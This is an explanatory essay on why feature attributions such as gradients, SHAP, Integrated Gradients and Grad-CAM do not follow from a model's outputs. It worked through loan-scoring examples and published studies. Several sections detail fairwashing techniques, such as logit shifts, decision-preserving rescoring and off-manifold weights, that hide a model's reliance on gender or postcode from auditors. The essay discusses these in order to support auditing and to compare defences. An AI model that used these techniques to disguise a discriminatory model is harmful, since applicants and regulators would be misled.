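# Why feature attributions are underdetermined and can therefore be manipulated

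## What a feature attribution is and what it means for one to be underdetermined

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a predictive model, meant to measure how much each input contributed to a particular output. For example, a bank might attribute a loan refusal to low income, or a hospital might attribute a diagnosis to one patch of an X-ray. Methods for producing such lists make up a large part of explainable AI, the branch of machine learning concerned with making complicated models understandable. Dozens of these methods exist, and according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), two of them applied to the same prediction often agree only in broad outline.

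Feature attributions are underdetermined partly because the things people can check about a model, usually its outputs, are consistent with more than one attribution. Someone with a reason to prefer one of those attributions can exploit this.

### A loan model, scored several ways

A model here is a function $f$ that takes some features and returns a number. Suppose a lender's model has three features: income $x_1$ in tens of thousands of pounds, savings $x_2$ in thousands of pounds, and a flag $x_3$ that equals 1 if the applicant lives in a certain postcode and 0 otherwise. The score is

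$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \min(x_1, x_2) - x_3,$$

and the lender approves anyone who scores 2 or more. An applicant earns £20,000, has £10,000 saved and lives in the flagged postcode, so $x = (2, 10, 1)$. The score is $2 - 1 = 1$, and the lender refuses the loan.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_j$ for each feature $j$, which is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes slightly. For this applicant, income is the smaller of the two amounts, so a small increase in income raises the score by the same amount, and a small increase in savings doesn't change it. The gradient is $(1, 0, -1)$, where the last entry treats the flag as if it were continuous. Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the feature's own value, $x_j \cdot \partial f / \partial x_j$, which gives $(2, 0, -1)$. This follows the practice of looking at coefficient times value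 in linear models.

Both methods use the slope of the function at one point only. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, objected to this with a one-variable network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the only feature there is has moved the output all the way from 0 to 1. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline: a reference input $x'$ to compare $x$ with. It adds up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

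$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The baseline could be a typical applicant with £50,000 of income, £3,000 of savings and no flag, so that $x' = (5, 3, 0)$ and the score is 3. Along the straight line from this baseline to the applicant being explained, income falls as $5 - 3\alpha$ and savings rise as $3 + 7\alpha$. Savings are the smaller of the two numbers for the first fifth of the way, and income is the smaller for the rest. So savings get $7 \times 0.2 = 1.4$, income gets $-3 \times 0.8 = -2.4$, and the postcode gets $-1$.

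These add up to $-2$, exactly the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. The property is called completeness. In the general form that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use, where the baseline may be a whole distribution $\mu$ of inputs, a method is complete if its attributions $\phi_j$ always satisfy

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

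Integrated Gradients satisfies it because of the chain rule. The partial derivatives under the integral, each multiplied by $(x_j - x'_j)$, sum to the derivative of $f$ along the line from $x'$ to $x$, and integrating that derivative gives $f(x) - f(x')$.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, gets to a complete attribution by another route. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are "present". With $d$ features in all, feature $j$ receives

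$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which is the average change in output when $j$ joins, over all the orders in which the features could arrive. A model cannot usually run with a feature missing, so something has to stand in for it. Lundberg and Lee use an expected output given the features that are present; the simplest stand-in, and the one used here, is the baseline applicant's value.

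We now start from the typical applicant and switch features over one at a time. If we switch income first, the score drops from 3 to 2, and switching savings later changes nothing. If we switch savings first, the score rises from 3 to 5, and switching income then lowers it to 2. Averaged over the two orders, the effect of income is $(-1 - 3)/2 = -2$ and that of savings is $(0 + 2)/2 = 1$. The flag lowers the score by 1 in any order.

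| Method | Income | Savings | Postcode | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | −2.4 | 1.4 | −1 | −2 |
| SHAP | −2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Income scores +2 in one row and −2.4 in another, and both scores are calculated correctly. The signs differ because gradient times input in effect compares the applicant's £20,000 with an income of zero, while Integrated Gradients compares it with £50,000. The difference between the last two rows is subtler, because they share a baseline and a total and differ only in how they divide it. Sundararajan and colleagues work through a similar example, also a minimum of two variables, in which Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to one variable and the Shapley value splits it evenly. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

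*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works without gradients or access to the model's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Those coefficients are the attribution. For the loan applicant, LIME would give savings a coefficient near zero if the copies stayed close to the original, and a positive one if enough of them had savings below income.

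### What people do with the numbers

One use of feature attributions is to catch a model that relies on something it should not. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing the patches LIME highlighted, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. Attribution succeeded here in a setting where no one was trying to hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

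In lending, the feature to catch might be a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. Lenders must also disclose their principal reasons for turning an applicant down, according to the US consumer-finance regulator's official commentary on refusal notices, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. A rejected applicant would also like to know what to change to be approved. Researchers call this recourse, and it depends on what the model would do with a different input.

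Auditors and supervisors are the other audience. The Bank for International Settlements paper *Managing explanations* (2025) treats explainability as essential for accountability and regulatory compliance in finance, and the Swiss banking-law site cdbf.ch advises banks to commission independent reviews that include SHAP and LIME tests. In the survey of 118 firms behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 81% of the firms using AI already used some explainability method, with 72% reporting feature importance and 64% SHAP.

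### Underdetermined by what?

An attribution is a well-defined quantity. Bilodeau and colleagues write a method as a function $\Phi(f, \mu, x)$ of the model, the baseline and the input. These three, along with any other settings the method has, determine a single list of numbers. For LIME, the settings include the random seed that generates the altered copies.

The claim that attributions are underdetermined is incomplete unless it specifies the evidence. Suppose the evidence is the model's outputs on ten thousand past applicants. Many combinations of model and settings may fit it. The evidence determines the attribution if every such combination yields the same one, and underdetermines it otherwise. When Sarpong and Commey write that attribution is "underdetermined without additional assumptions", for instance, they hold fixed the total change in output between a baseline and an input. Different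 paths between those two points split that total differently.

Three kinds of underdetermination need to be distinguished because they have different remedies. A model's outputs do not determine the attribution, the model does not determine the settings of the attribution method, and the attribution does not determine the model's behaviour.

A model's outputs on real data don't determine its feature attributions. Suppose the lender's files also record which branch took each application, and that one branch handles all applications from the flagged postcode and no others. Let $x_4 = 1$ for that branch and $0$ for the rest. The model $g = \min(x_1, x_2) - x_4$ then gives every applicant on file the same score as $f$. But when the four calculations in the table are run on $g$, they all assign the $-1$ to branch and zero to postcode. The two models differ only on applicants who don't appear in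 the data, such as a resident of the flagged postcode who applied at another branch, so no number of real applications can distinguish them.

The gap depends on that restriction to real applications. If two models agree on every conceivable input, their gradients and Integrated Gradients also agree, as do their SHAP values if the same stand-in is used for missing features. Sundararajan and colleagues required this of any attribution method and called it implementation invariance. They pointed out that two older techniques, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it, because they can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function but are wired differently. For the methods in the table, knowing the full formula closes this gap.

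That person still has to choose the settings. If they keep $f$ and the applicant the same but replace the typical applicant with one who barely passes (£20,000 of income, £3,000 of savings, no flag, score 2), Integrated Gradients and SHAP both return $(0, 0, -1)$. Both methods now attribute the whole difference in score to the postcode, whereas income had the largest negative entry when the comparison was with the typical applicant.

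This choice comes up in lending. The CFPB commentary does not require any one method of selecting reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. It describes two acceptable methods, which rank factors by how far the applicant fell below the average, either for all applicants or for those at or slightly above the passing mark. For an ordinary scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor, these shortfalls are SHAP values with their signs reversed, and choosing the comparison group means choosing the baseline. The commentary also forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason, but which factors count as principal can depend on the comparison group.

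Some theorems establish that only one attribution method satisfies a given set of properties, but they still leave choices to the user. Lundberg and Lee prove that the Shapley formula is the only additive attribution with three properties they consider desirable, once someone has decided what stands in for a missing feature. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients and gives new characterizations, each based on a different set of axioms. A reader who accepts one of those sets has a method but must still choose a baseline.

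The remaining gap runs in the other direction, from the attribution back to the model. Go back to the typical applicant as baseline, where Integrated Gradients gave $(-2.4, 1.4, -1)$, and consider a different model:

$$h(x_1, x_2, x_3) = 0.8\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2 - x_3 - 1.6.$$

For a linear model, Integrated Gradients multiplies each coefficient by the difference from the baseline. That gives $0.8 \times (-3) = -2.4$ for income, $0.2 \times 7 = 1.4$ for savings and $-1$ for the postcode. The models $f$ and $h$ have the same attribution, and both give the two applicants scores of 1 and 3. Under $f$, another £10,000 of income lifts the refused applicant's score to 2 and wins approval, while extra savings achieve nothing. Under $h$, the same raise lifts the score only to 1.8, but another £5,000 of savings wins approval. Someone advising the applicant from the attribution alone can't know which advice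 is right.

An attribution of zero can mislead in the same way. With the barely passing applicant as baseline, income received an attribution of 0 under $f$, yet a raise would overturn the refusal. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that treated near-zero attributions as evidence of no effect, concluding that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's survival measure. They prove that, for rich enough classes of models, someone using only SHAP or Integrated Gradients can't be sure of beating random guessing on whether changing a feature would change the output. Running the model on the changed input helps answer that question, but knowing the settings doesn't.

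### From a gap to a manipulation

Manipulating an attribution means deliberately changing it while keeping the outputs people check the same, or nearly so. Each gap allows this, because when two attributions fit everything the checker looks at, whoever controls the rest can choose which one appears. A lender who doesn't want "postcode" at the top of a report could switch from $f$ to $g$, or compare applicants with the average applicant instead of the borderline one, without changing any score on file. How much this matters in practice depends on how much the available attributions differ and how easily someone can produce the one they want.

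What such a party may control falls under four heads:

- The model's weights. A developer can retrain or edit a network so that its outputs on ordinary data hold still while its gradients, or its outputs on unusual inputs, change.
- The input. If the loan applicant's file recorded £20,000 of savings instead of £10,000, the score under $f$ would still be 1, but Integrated Gradients against the typical applicant would shift to $-2.7$ for income and $1.7$ for savings.
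- The settings of the method: the baseline, the path, the stand-in for missing features, the size of LIME's neighbourhood. Random sampling belongs here as well. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty in its explanations, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had called the method fairly robust to sampling noise. Where the seed does make a difference, a person can rerun the method and keep the run they like.
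- The choice of model. Training often produces many models with nearly the same error (the Rashomon set), and a developer can pick among them by their attributions without tampering with any.

Few parties control all four. A bank that builds its own model and writes its own explanations does, but one that buys a model from a vendor may control only the settings and the choice of vendor. An applicant controls, at most, some of the information on the form.

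## Models with the same outputs and different gradients

The lender who moved a penalty from postcode to branch changed the attribution without changing any score on file. How much the attribution can change this way depends on which outputs must stay the same. Someone might check a classifier's probabilities, its final decisions, or its scores on real data. For each of these checks, a second model can pass and still have a very different gradient.

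### Adding the same function to every class score

A classifier usually computes one number per class, the logit, and then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Adding the same amount $t$ to every logit multiplies each exponential in the softmax by $e^t$, and these factors cancel. The amount may depend on the input, so for any function $g(x)$, the logits $z_c(x) + g(x)$ give the same probabilities as $z_c(x)$ on every input, while the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, concluded that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own. This is a problem because people usually explain a single logit. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations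 with Off-Manifold Detergent*, describe computing attributions before the softmax as the convention in the standard software libraries.

A classifier with two classes, two features and the logits $(x_1, -x_1)$ gives class 1 a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-2x_1})$, which does not depend on $x_2$. Adding $100\,x_2$ to both logits changes the gradient of the first from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 100)$ and that of the second from $(-1, 0)$ to $(-1, 100)$. For either class, $x_2$ now looks a hundred times as important as $x_1$, although changing $x_2$ still has no effect on either probability. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have the same problem when applied to the logits, because the attribution they give $x_2$ is 100 times its distance from the baseline.

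This is consistent with the earlier rule that two models with equal outputs everywhere have equal gradients. The two models here compute different logits and agree only after the softmax, so the person checking the model looks at the softmax probabilities while the attribution method explains the logits.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, a widely used image classifier, and explained its outputs with Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap by combining the activity maps of a late layer, weighted by the gradient of a class score. They summed the activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. The probabilities stayed the same, but the heatmaps moved to the upper left corner of the image. This happened for the classes "soccer ball" and "maze" on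 a photograph of a ball on a pitch, and again for a picture of a dog. They show heatmaps for only a handful of images, but the probabilities stay the same for any image, because an amount added to every logit cancels out in the softmax.

The edit needed no retraining. Further training wouldn't remove it, because the loss depends on the probabilities and so its derivative with respect to the added term is zero. Lerma and Lucas suggest that anyone with access to a model repository could make such a change and that it would be hard to notice.

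The same freedom exists in models that nobody has tampered with. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) kept pretrained image networks fixed and trained only a final classification layer. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all the logits equally, so cross-entropy, the usual training objective, has infinitely many equally good solutions. They show two such layers that make identical predictions on every input. When they explained a class on a grid of images from different classes, 65.7% of the positive attribution fell in the correct cell with one layer and 11.9% with the other. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the corresponding distortion in class activation maps, the family of heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM. Adding a constant to every class's weight for one feature map leaves the probabilities unchanged but inflates that feature in the heatmap.

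Changing the training objective helps when the problem is accidental. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so raising all the logits together changes the loss. Gairola and colleagues found that layers trained this way gave better-localised attributions across several attribution and pretraining methods. Someone who wants a misleading heatmap can still train with ordinary cross-entropy or edit the logits afterwards.

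A better defense against this manipulation is to explain the difference between two logits, which the shift doesn't change because $g$ cancels. In the example the difference is $2x_1$, with gradient $(2, 0)$, with or without the added $100\,x_2$. These differences also determine the probabilities. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, apply this to heatmaps that split each logit exactly among regions of the image. They prove that adding the same matrix to every class's map leaves the prediction unchanged, whatever the matrix, and that subtracting one class's map from another's cancels it. They call the resulting maps unique, which is correct with respect to the shift, but two networks that agree only on real images can still have different maps of this kind.

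The probability itself is another safe target. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give the short proof. For any input or internal activation $x$,

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_i (\delta_{ic} - p_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x},$$

where $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 if $i = c$ and 0 otherwise. A shift adds the same $\partial t / \partial x$ to every term, and since the probabilities sum to 1, the brackets sum to $1 - 1 = 0$.

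However, the gradients of probabilities fade when the model is confident. In the two-class example, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $2p_1(1 - p_1)$, which is 0.5 at $x_1 = 0$ and about 0.00009 at $x_1 = 5$. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows a photograph of an axolotl for which the heatmap computed from the probability fails to highlight the animal, while the one computed from the logit highlights it. The paper proposes adding the logit's map to a weighted sum of the differences between classes. This prevents the fading but makes the result sensitive to the shift again, since one of the terms is the map of a single logit. Lerma and Lucas advise that Grad-CAM may work better with logits because of the fading, but Grad-CAM on logits is the combination that their VGG19 edit defeats. Logit differences avoid both problems but require choosing which class to compare with.

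The protection also assumes that the two models' probabilities agree exactly. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, fast ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss. This changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 100{,}000$, those limits are 0.001 and 100. So an auditor who tolerates any difference in the outputs, however small, puts no limit on how much the gradients can differ, even with access to every possible input.

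Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a fixed baseline are much more robust to the ripple. Adding a function of one feature to a model changes that feature's score under both methods by the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. For this ripple, the change is at most 0.002.

### Keeping only the decisions

Many people who check a model, such as rejected applicants, see only its decisions and not its probabilities. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that a model's decisions barely constrain its gradients. Let a classifier answer yes or no according to the sign of a score $h$, and let $g$ be any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function. Then for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is another score $\hat h$ that gives the same answer as $h$ on every input, and whose gradient equals that of $g$ at every point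 more than $\epsilon/2$ from the decision boundary.

The construction is simple. Where the answer is yes, slide $g$ upwards until it is positive. Where the answer is no, slide it downwards until it is negative. In symbols, with a small constant $c > 0$,

$$\hat h = g - \inf g + c \quad\text{(yes)}, \qquad \hat h = g - \sup g - c \quad\text{(no)}.$$

Adding a constant to a function doesn't change its gradient. The two pieces don't meet at the boundary, so within $\epsilon/2$ of it the construction multiplies them by $2d(x)/\epsilon$, where $d(x)$ is the distance to the boundary. This makes both pieces zero at the boundary without changing their signs elsewhere.

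The loan model $f = \min(x_1, x_2) - x_3$, which approves at 2 or more, illustrates the result. Suppose no applicant has more than £100,000 saved, and let $g = x_2/100$, which lies between 0 and 1. With $c = 0.01$, and outside a thin strip around the threshold, the new score is $x_2/100 + 0.01$ for everyone $f$ approves and $x_2/100 - 1.01$ for everyone it refuses. The lender now approves at zero or above, and every decision is the same as before. But the gradient is $(0, 0.01, 0)$ for anyone outside the strip, including the refused applicant from the flagged postcode, so the postcode's attribution is zero even though it still counts against applicants exactly as much as before.

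The theorem guarantees that the replacement model makes the same decisions, but not that it gives the same scores. An auditor who has the old scores would notice the replacement immediately, because applicants with the same savings and the same decision now get the same score, whatever they earn.

It is also limited to the gradient at a point. Integrated Gradients from the typical applicant $(5, 3, 0)$ to the refused one $(2, 10, 1)$ follows a line that crosses the threshold, where the new score drops steeply. If the strip is very thin, the attribution is about $-0.765$ for income, $0.07$ for savings and $-0.255$ for the postcode, so the postcode reappears. If the baseline is instead another refused applicant and the line between the two stays within the refused region, the postcode disappears again and savings get the whole score.

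### Keeping every score on real data

Even full-precision logits for every applicant the lender has ever seen or will see would not let an auditor determine most of the gradient, because real inputs occupy so little of the space of possible inputs.

A picture of a handwritten digit with 32 × 32 pixels is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, but nearly all points in that space look like static. Researchers widely assume that real images lie on or near a surface, the data manifold, whose dimension $d$ is much lower than the dimension $D$ of the full space. From a given image, one can move along the surface, for example by slanting the digit a little, or perpendicular to it, by changing pixels in ways that no handwriting would produce. The directions along the surface make up its tangent space at that image.

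Anders and colleagues prove an extension theorem. Let $S$ be a smooth $d$-dimensional surface in $D$-dimensional space that is closed as a set and doesn't run back into itself, and let $f$ be any smooth function on $S$. For any choice of derivatives in the $D - d$ directions perpendicular to $S$ that varies smoothly along $S$, there is a smooth function $F$ on the whole space that equals $f$ on $S$ and has those perpendicular derivatives there.

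The perpendicular derivatives are free because each one compares the output at a realistic input with the output at a nearby unrealistic input, which the data don't determine. Derivatives along the surface compare the outputs at two nearby realistic inputs, and the data determine both.

To turn this into a proof, describe each point near $S$ by two lists of coordinates: $d$ numbers $s$ that give a position along the surface, and $D - d$ numbers $n$ that give the displacement away from it and are all zero on $S$. Writing $v(s)$ for the list of perpendicular derivatives one wants at $s$, define

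$$F(s, n) = f(s) + v(s) \cdot n.$$

On $S$ the displacement $n$ is zero, so $F = f$ there, and the derivatives with respect to $n$ are the chosen $v(s)$. A curved surface may need many such patches, which the proof blends using smooth weights that add up to 1. Blending preserves the derivatives on $S$. The weights' own derivatives contribute extra terms, but all the patches have the same value $f$ on $S$, so these terms sum to $f$ times the derivative of 1, which is zero.

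The theorem gives a bound on how closely a manipulator can imitate a chosen attribution. Let $h = (h_1, \dots, h_D)$ be the target, and set each perpendicular derivative equal to the target's component. Those $D - d$ components then match exactly. The other $d$ stay as they were. If every component of both the original gradient and the target lies between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, none of those $d$ can be off by more than 1, so

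$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} - h_i\right)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}.$$

For example, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) generated digit images with $d = 10$ and $D = 1{,}024$ in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. With these values, the bound is just under 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.1 per component. Anders and colleagues prove the same bound for gradient times input and for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

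The bound assumes that the data lie exactly on the surface. Squeezing the components into the range from $-0.5$ to $0.5$ is harmless if people read an attribution only for relative importance.

The bound also assumes, less obviously, that the components refer to coordinates that follow the surface. It can fail for components in the original features. Suppose all $D$ features are equal in every real input, so that the data lie on a line and $d = 1$, and suppose the model's gradient is 0.5 in each feature. Moving along the line changes all the features together, so any model with the same outputs there must have gradient components that sum to $D/2$. A target of $-0.5$ in each feature sums to $-D/2$. The nearest gradient the manipulator can reach misses by 1 in every feature, so the mean squared error is 1, whereas the bound would give $1/D$. A manipulator can therefore match a target closely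 only if the target is close to the original gradient in directions along the data.

The theorem also establishes only that a suitable function exists. For curved surfaces and neural networks, Anders and colleagues had to approximate that function by training, and a later section covers their results. For a flat surface and a linear score, the manipulated model has an explicit formula.

Their example is a bank that scores applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender (1 for men, −1 for women), 0.1 on income and 0 on taxes paid, then converts the score into a probability of approval. With income scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is positive for every man and negative for every woman, so gender decides every case at a cut-off of one half. The gradient of the probability is proportional to the weights, so it shows that gender matters most.

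Suppose everyone pays tax at a flat 40%, so that taxes are $0.4 \times$ income. Then $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every real applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the score. Adding 1,000 times $(0, 0.4, -1)$ turns the weights into

$$(0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000).$$

For a man with an income of 0.5 who pays 0.2 in tax, the old score is $0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95$ and the new score is $0.9 + 200.05 - 200 = 0.95$. Under gradient times input, gender's share of the total absolute attribution falls from about 95% to about 0.2%. The explanation now suggests that the bank bases its decisions on people's finances, but the bank still refuses every woman. Presenting explanations that make an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing.

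Anders and colleagues call the example oversimplified, and it would be fragile in practice because an error of 0.001 in an applicant's recorded taxes would change the score by 1, more than gender contributes. A careful bank would use a smaller multiple. With 10 instead of 1,000, the weights are $(0.9, 4.1, -10)$, the same error changes the score by only 0.01, and taxes still have the largest weight.

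The weight on gender also stays at 0.9. The bank has only made it less prominent by giving other features larger weights. The bank could lower gender's weight without changing the model's outputs only if another feature, such as the applicant's title (Mr or Ms), duplicated gender in the data, as the branch duplicated the postcode.

### Projecting the gradient onto the data

Anders and colleagues propose projecting the gradient onto the tangent directions of the data manifold, which removes the perpendicular part that the data leave free. Two models that agree on the whole manifold must have the same projected gradient, because their derivatives agree in every tangent direction.

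In the bank's case the tangent directions are $(1, 0, 0)$, for gender, treated as if it were continuous, and $(0, 1, 0.4)$, for a rise in income with the tax that goes with it. Projecting a weight vector $(w_1, w_2, w_3)$ leaves $w_1$ alone and replaces the other two weights by

$$\frac{w_2 + 0.4\,w_3}{1 + 0.4^2}\,(1,\ 0.4).$$

The numerator is 0.1 for the original weights and $400.1 - 400 = 0.1$ for the manipulated weights. Both models therefore get about $(0.9, 0.086, 0.034)$, and the reliance on gender is visible in each.

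This remedy hides which features a model's formula uses. The original model didn't use taxes at all, but the projection gives them some credit. Applied to the two loan models, one that penalises the postcode and one that penalises the branch, it would give each feature $-0.5$ in both, because the two formulas differ only for applicants who don't exist. The choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values, discussed in the next section, involves the same trade-off.

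The split between income and taxes also depends partly on units, because the meaning of "perpendicular" depends on how a unit of income is compared with a unit of tax. In the original units, multiplying the projected gradient by the inputs gives income 86% of the joint contribution of income and taxes. If the bank records taxes in units a tenth the size, so that taxes are 4 × income, the same calculation gives income 6%. The data determine the joint contribution, which is 0.1 times income in either case. The problem is less pressing for images, because pixels all have the same units, but incomes, ages and postcodes in a spreadsheet have no natural common scale.

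The hardest part in practice is finding the surface. Anders and colleagues used two methods. For simple images such as handwritten digits, they took an image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a 30-dimensional plane through them, choosing the number of dimensions by checking how well the plane could reproduce the images. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the nearest neighbours of a photograph weren't slight variations of it, so they trained an autoencoder instead, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Small changes to the code show which changes to the image keep it realistic. Training took about 48 hours on four GPUs. They describe larger collections such as ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging, and they prove that the autoencoder finds the right directions only in the limit where it rebuilds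 every image perfectly.

Errors in the estimate matter most when the manipulation is large. Suppose the auditor estimates the tax rate as 41% instead of 40%. The original model's projected gradient hardly changes: $(0.9, 0.086, 0.035)$. The manipulated model's becomes about $(0.9, -8.5, -3.5)$, so gender again has the smallest component in magnitude. An auditor who has only the bank's version would get a clear but misleading answer and, without the original for comparison, could not see that the two models disagree. However, Anders and colleagues trained image models specifically to manipulate projected gradients and found these gradients considerably harder to change than ordinary ones.

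The guarantee carries over to Integrated Gradients only if the whole straight line between the baseline image and the input image lies on the data manifold. Even when both images are realistic, the line between them generally passes through unrealistic ones. Anders and colleagues work around this by using the projection at the input for every point on the line, which they report works better in practice.

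### Why ordinary gradients still look sensible

The gradients of ordinary networks often pick out the object in the picture, even though one would expect them to look like noise if so much of the gradient can change without affecting the outputs. Srinivas and Fleuret set out to explain why.

Their idea starts from the softmax shift. One can read a classifier's logits as the logarithm of a probability density over images, up to a constant:

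$$p(x, y = i) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{Z}.$$

Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the softmax, so this reading is consistent with the classifier's behavior. Adding $g(x)$ to every logit changes the implicit likelihood of the image $x$ but not the class assigned to it. Under this reading, the gradient of a logit is the gradient of the log-density of images in that class. Training does not require this implicit density to be accurate. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that it is roughly accurate in ordinary networks anyway, and that gradients look sensible to the extent that it is.

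They tested this by training four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was standard. The second had an extra score-matching term, which pushes the implicit density towards the real one, and the third had an "anti-score-matching" term, which pushes it away. The fourth had a penalty on the size of the gradient. To check that the terms worked, they generated images from each network by gradient ascent from random starting points and measured how often an independent classifier recognised the intended class.

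| Network | Test accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score-matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

To judge the gradients, they then replaced the pixels that each network's gradient ranked as least important with the image's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy. If the ranking is good, erasing those pixels should barely reduce accuracy. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks kept the most accuracy and the anti-score-matched network kept the least, as expected from the hypothesis.

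A network trained with such terms might simply tolerate erased pixels better, so Srinivas and Fleuret ran a second test that used all four sets of gradients to explain the same standard network. The gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified that network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This is good evidence for their view, but it also weakens the case for using gradients as explanations. If another model's gradient describes a network better than its own, much of what makes a gradient informative comes from the data and has little to do with the particular network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret models and, where that is unavoidable, recommend networks trained with one of the two helpful terms.

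The hypothesis leaves much unexplained. The standard network had a poor implicit density, which was higher for noisy images than for real ones. The gradient penalty produced better images than score-matching did, although nobody designed it to model a density. Srinivas and Fleuret also say they don't know why ordinary training should align the density with the data.

Bordt and colleagues later measured how much of an ordinary gradient the data determine, by dividing the length of its projection onto the tangent space by its full length. A random direction would score about $\sqrt{d/D}$, which is 0.1 for their 1,024-pixel digits. The gradients of a standard network averaged 0.31, and gradient times input averaged 0.40. The gradient is therefore clearly related to the data, but because squared lengths add, a score of 0.31 means that only about a tenth of its squared length lies along the surface,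 and the rest is in directions that the data don't constrain.

They also found that the fraction rose quickly early in training and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Even a highly accurate network can have gradients outside the tangent space. They constructed a classification problem on which a network with no test errors has gradients that lie in the tangent space for more than 49% of inputs and are exactly perpendicular to it for more than another 49%.

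A gradient that lies along the data will look good to people whether or not it is informative. In a user study by Bordt and colleagues, participants compared the tangent and perpendicular parts of digit attributions 600 times. They chose the tangent part as more structured in 580 cases and the perpendicular part in none. But a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, even though it has no connection to any model, so Bordt and colleagues treat alignment with the data as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Projected gradients call for the same caution because they will tend to look convincing whatever the model does.

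Training with a gradient penalty or against adversarially chosen perturbations raises the aligned share. Adversarial training raised it from 0.31 to 0.68 in the digit network. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation. They prove that, for very small random perturbations, having gradients along the data manifold is equivalent to being insensitive to perturbations off it. They also observe that a penalty on the squared gradient splits into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can shrink without reducing accuracy, but shrinking the part along the manifold makes the classifier less accurate because it has to tell real images apart.

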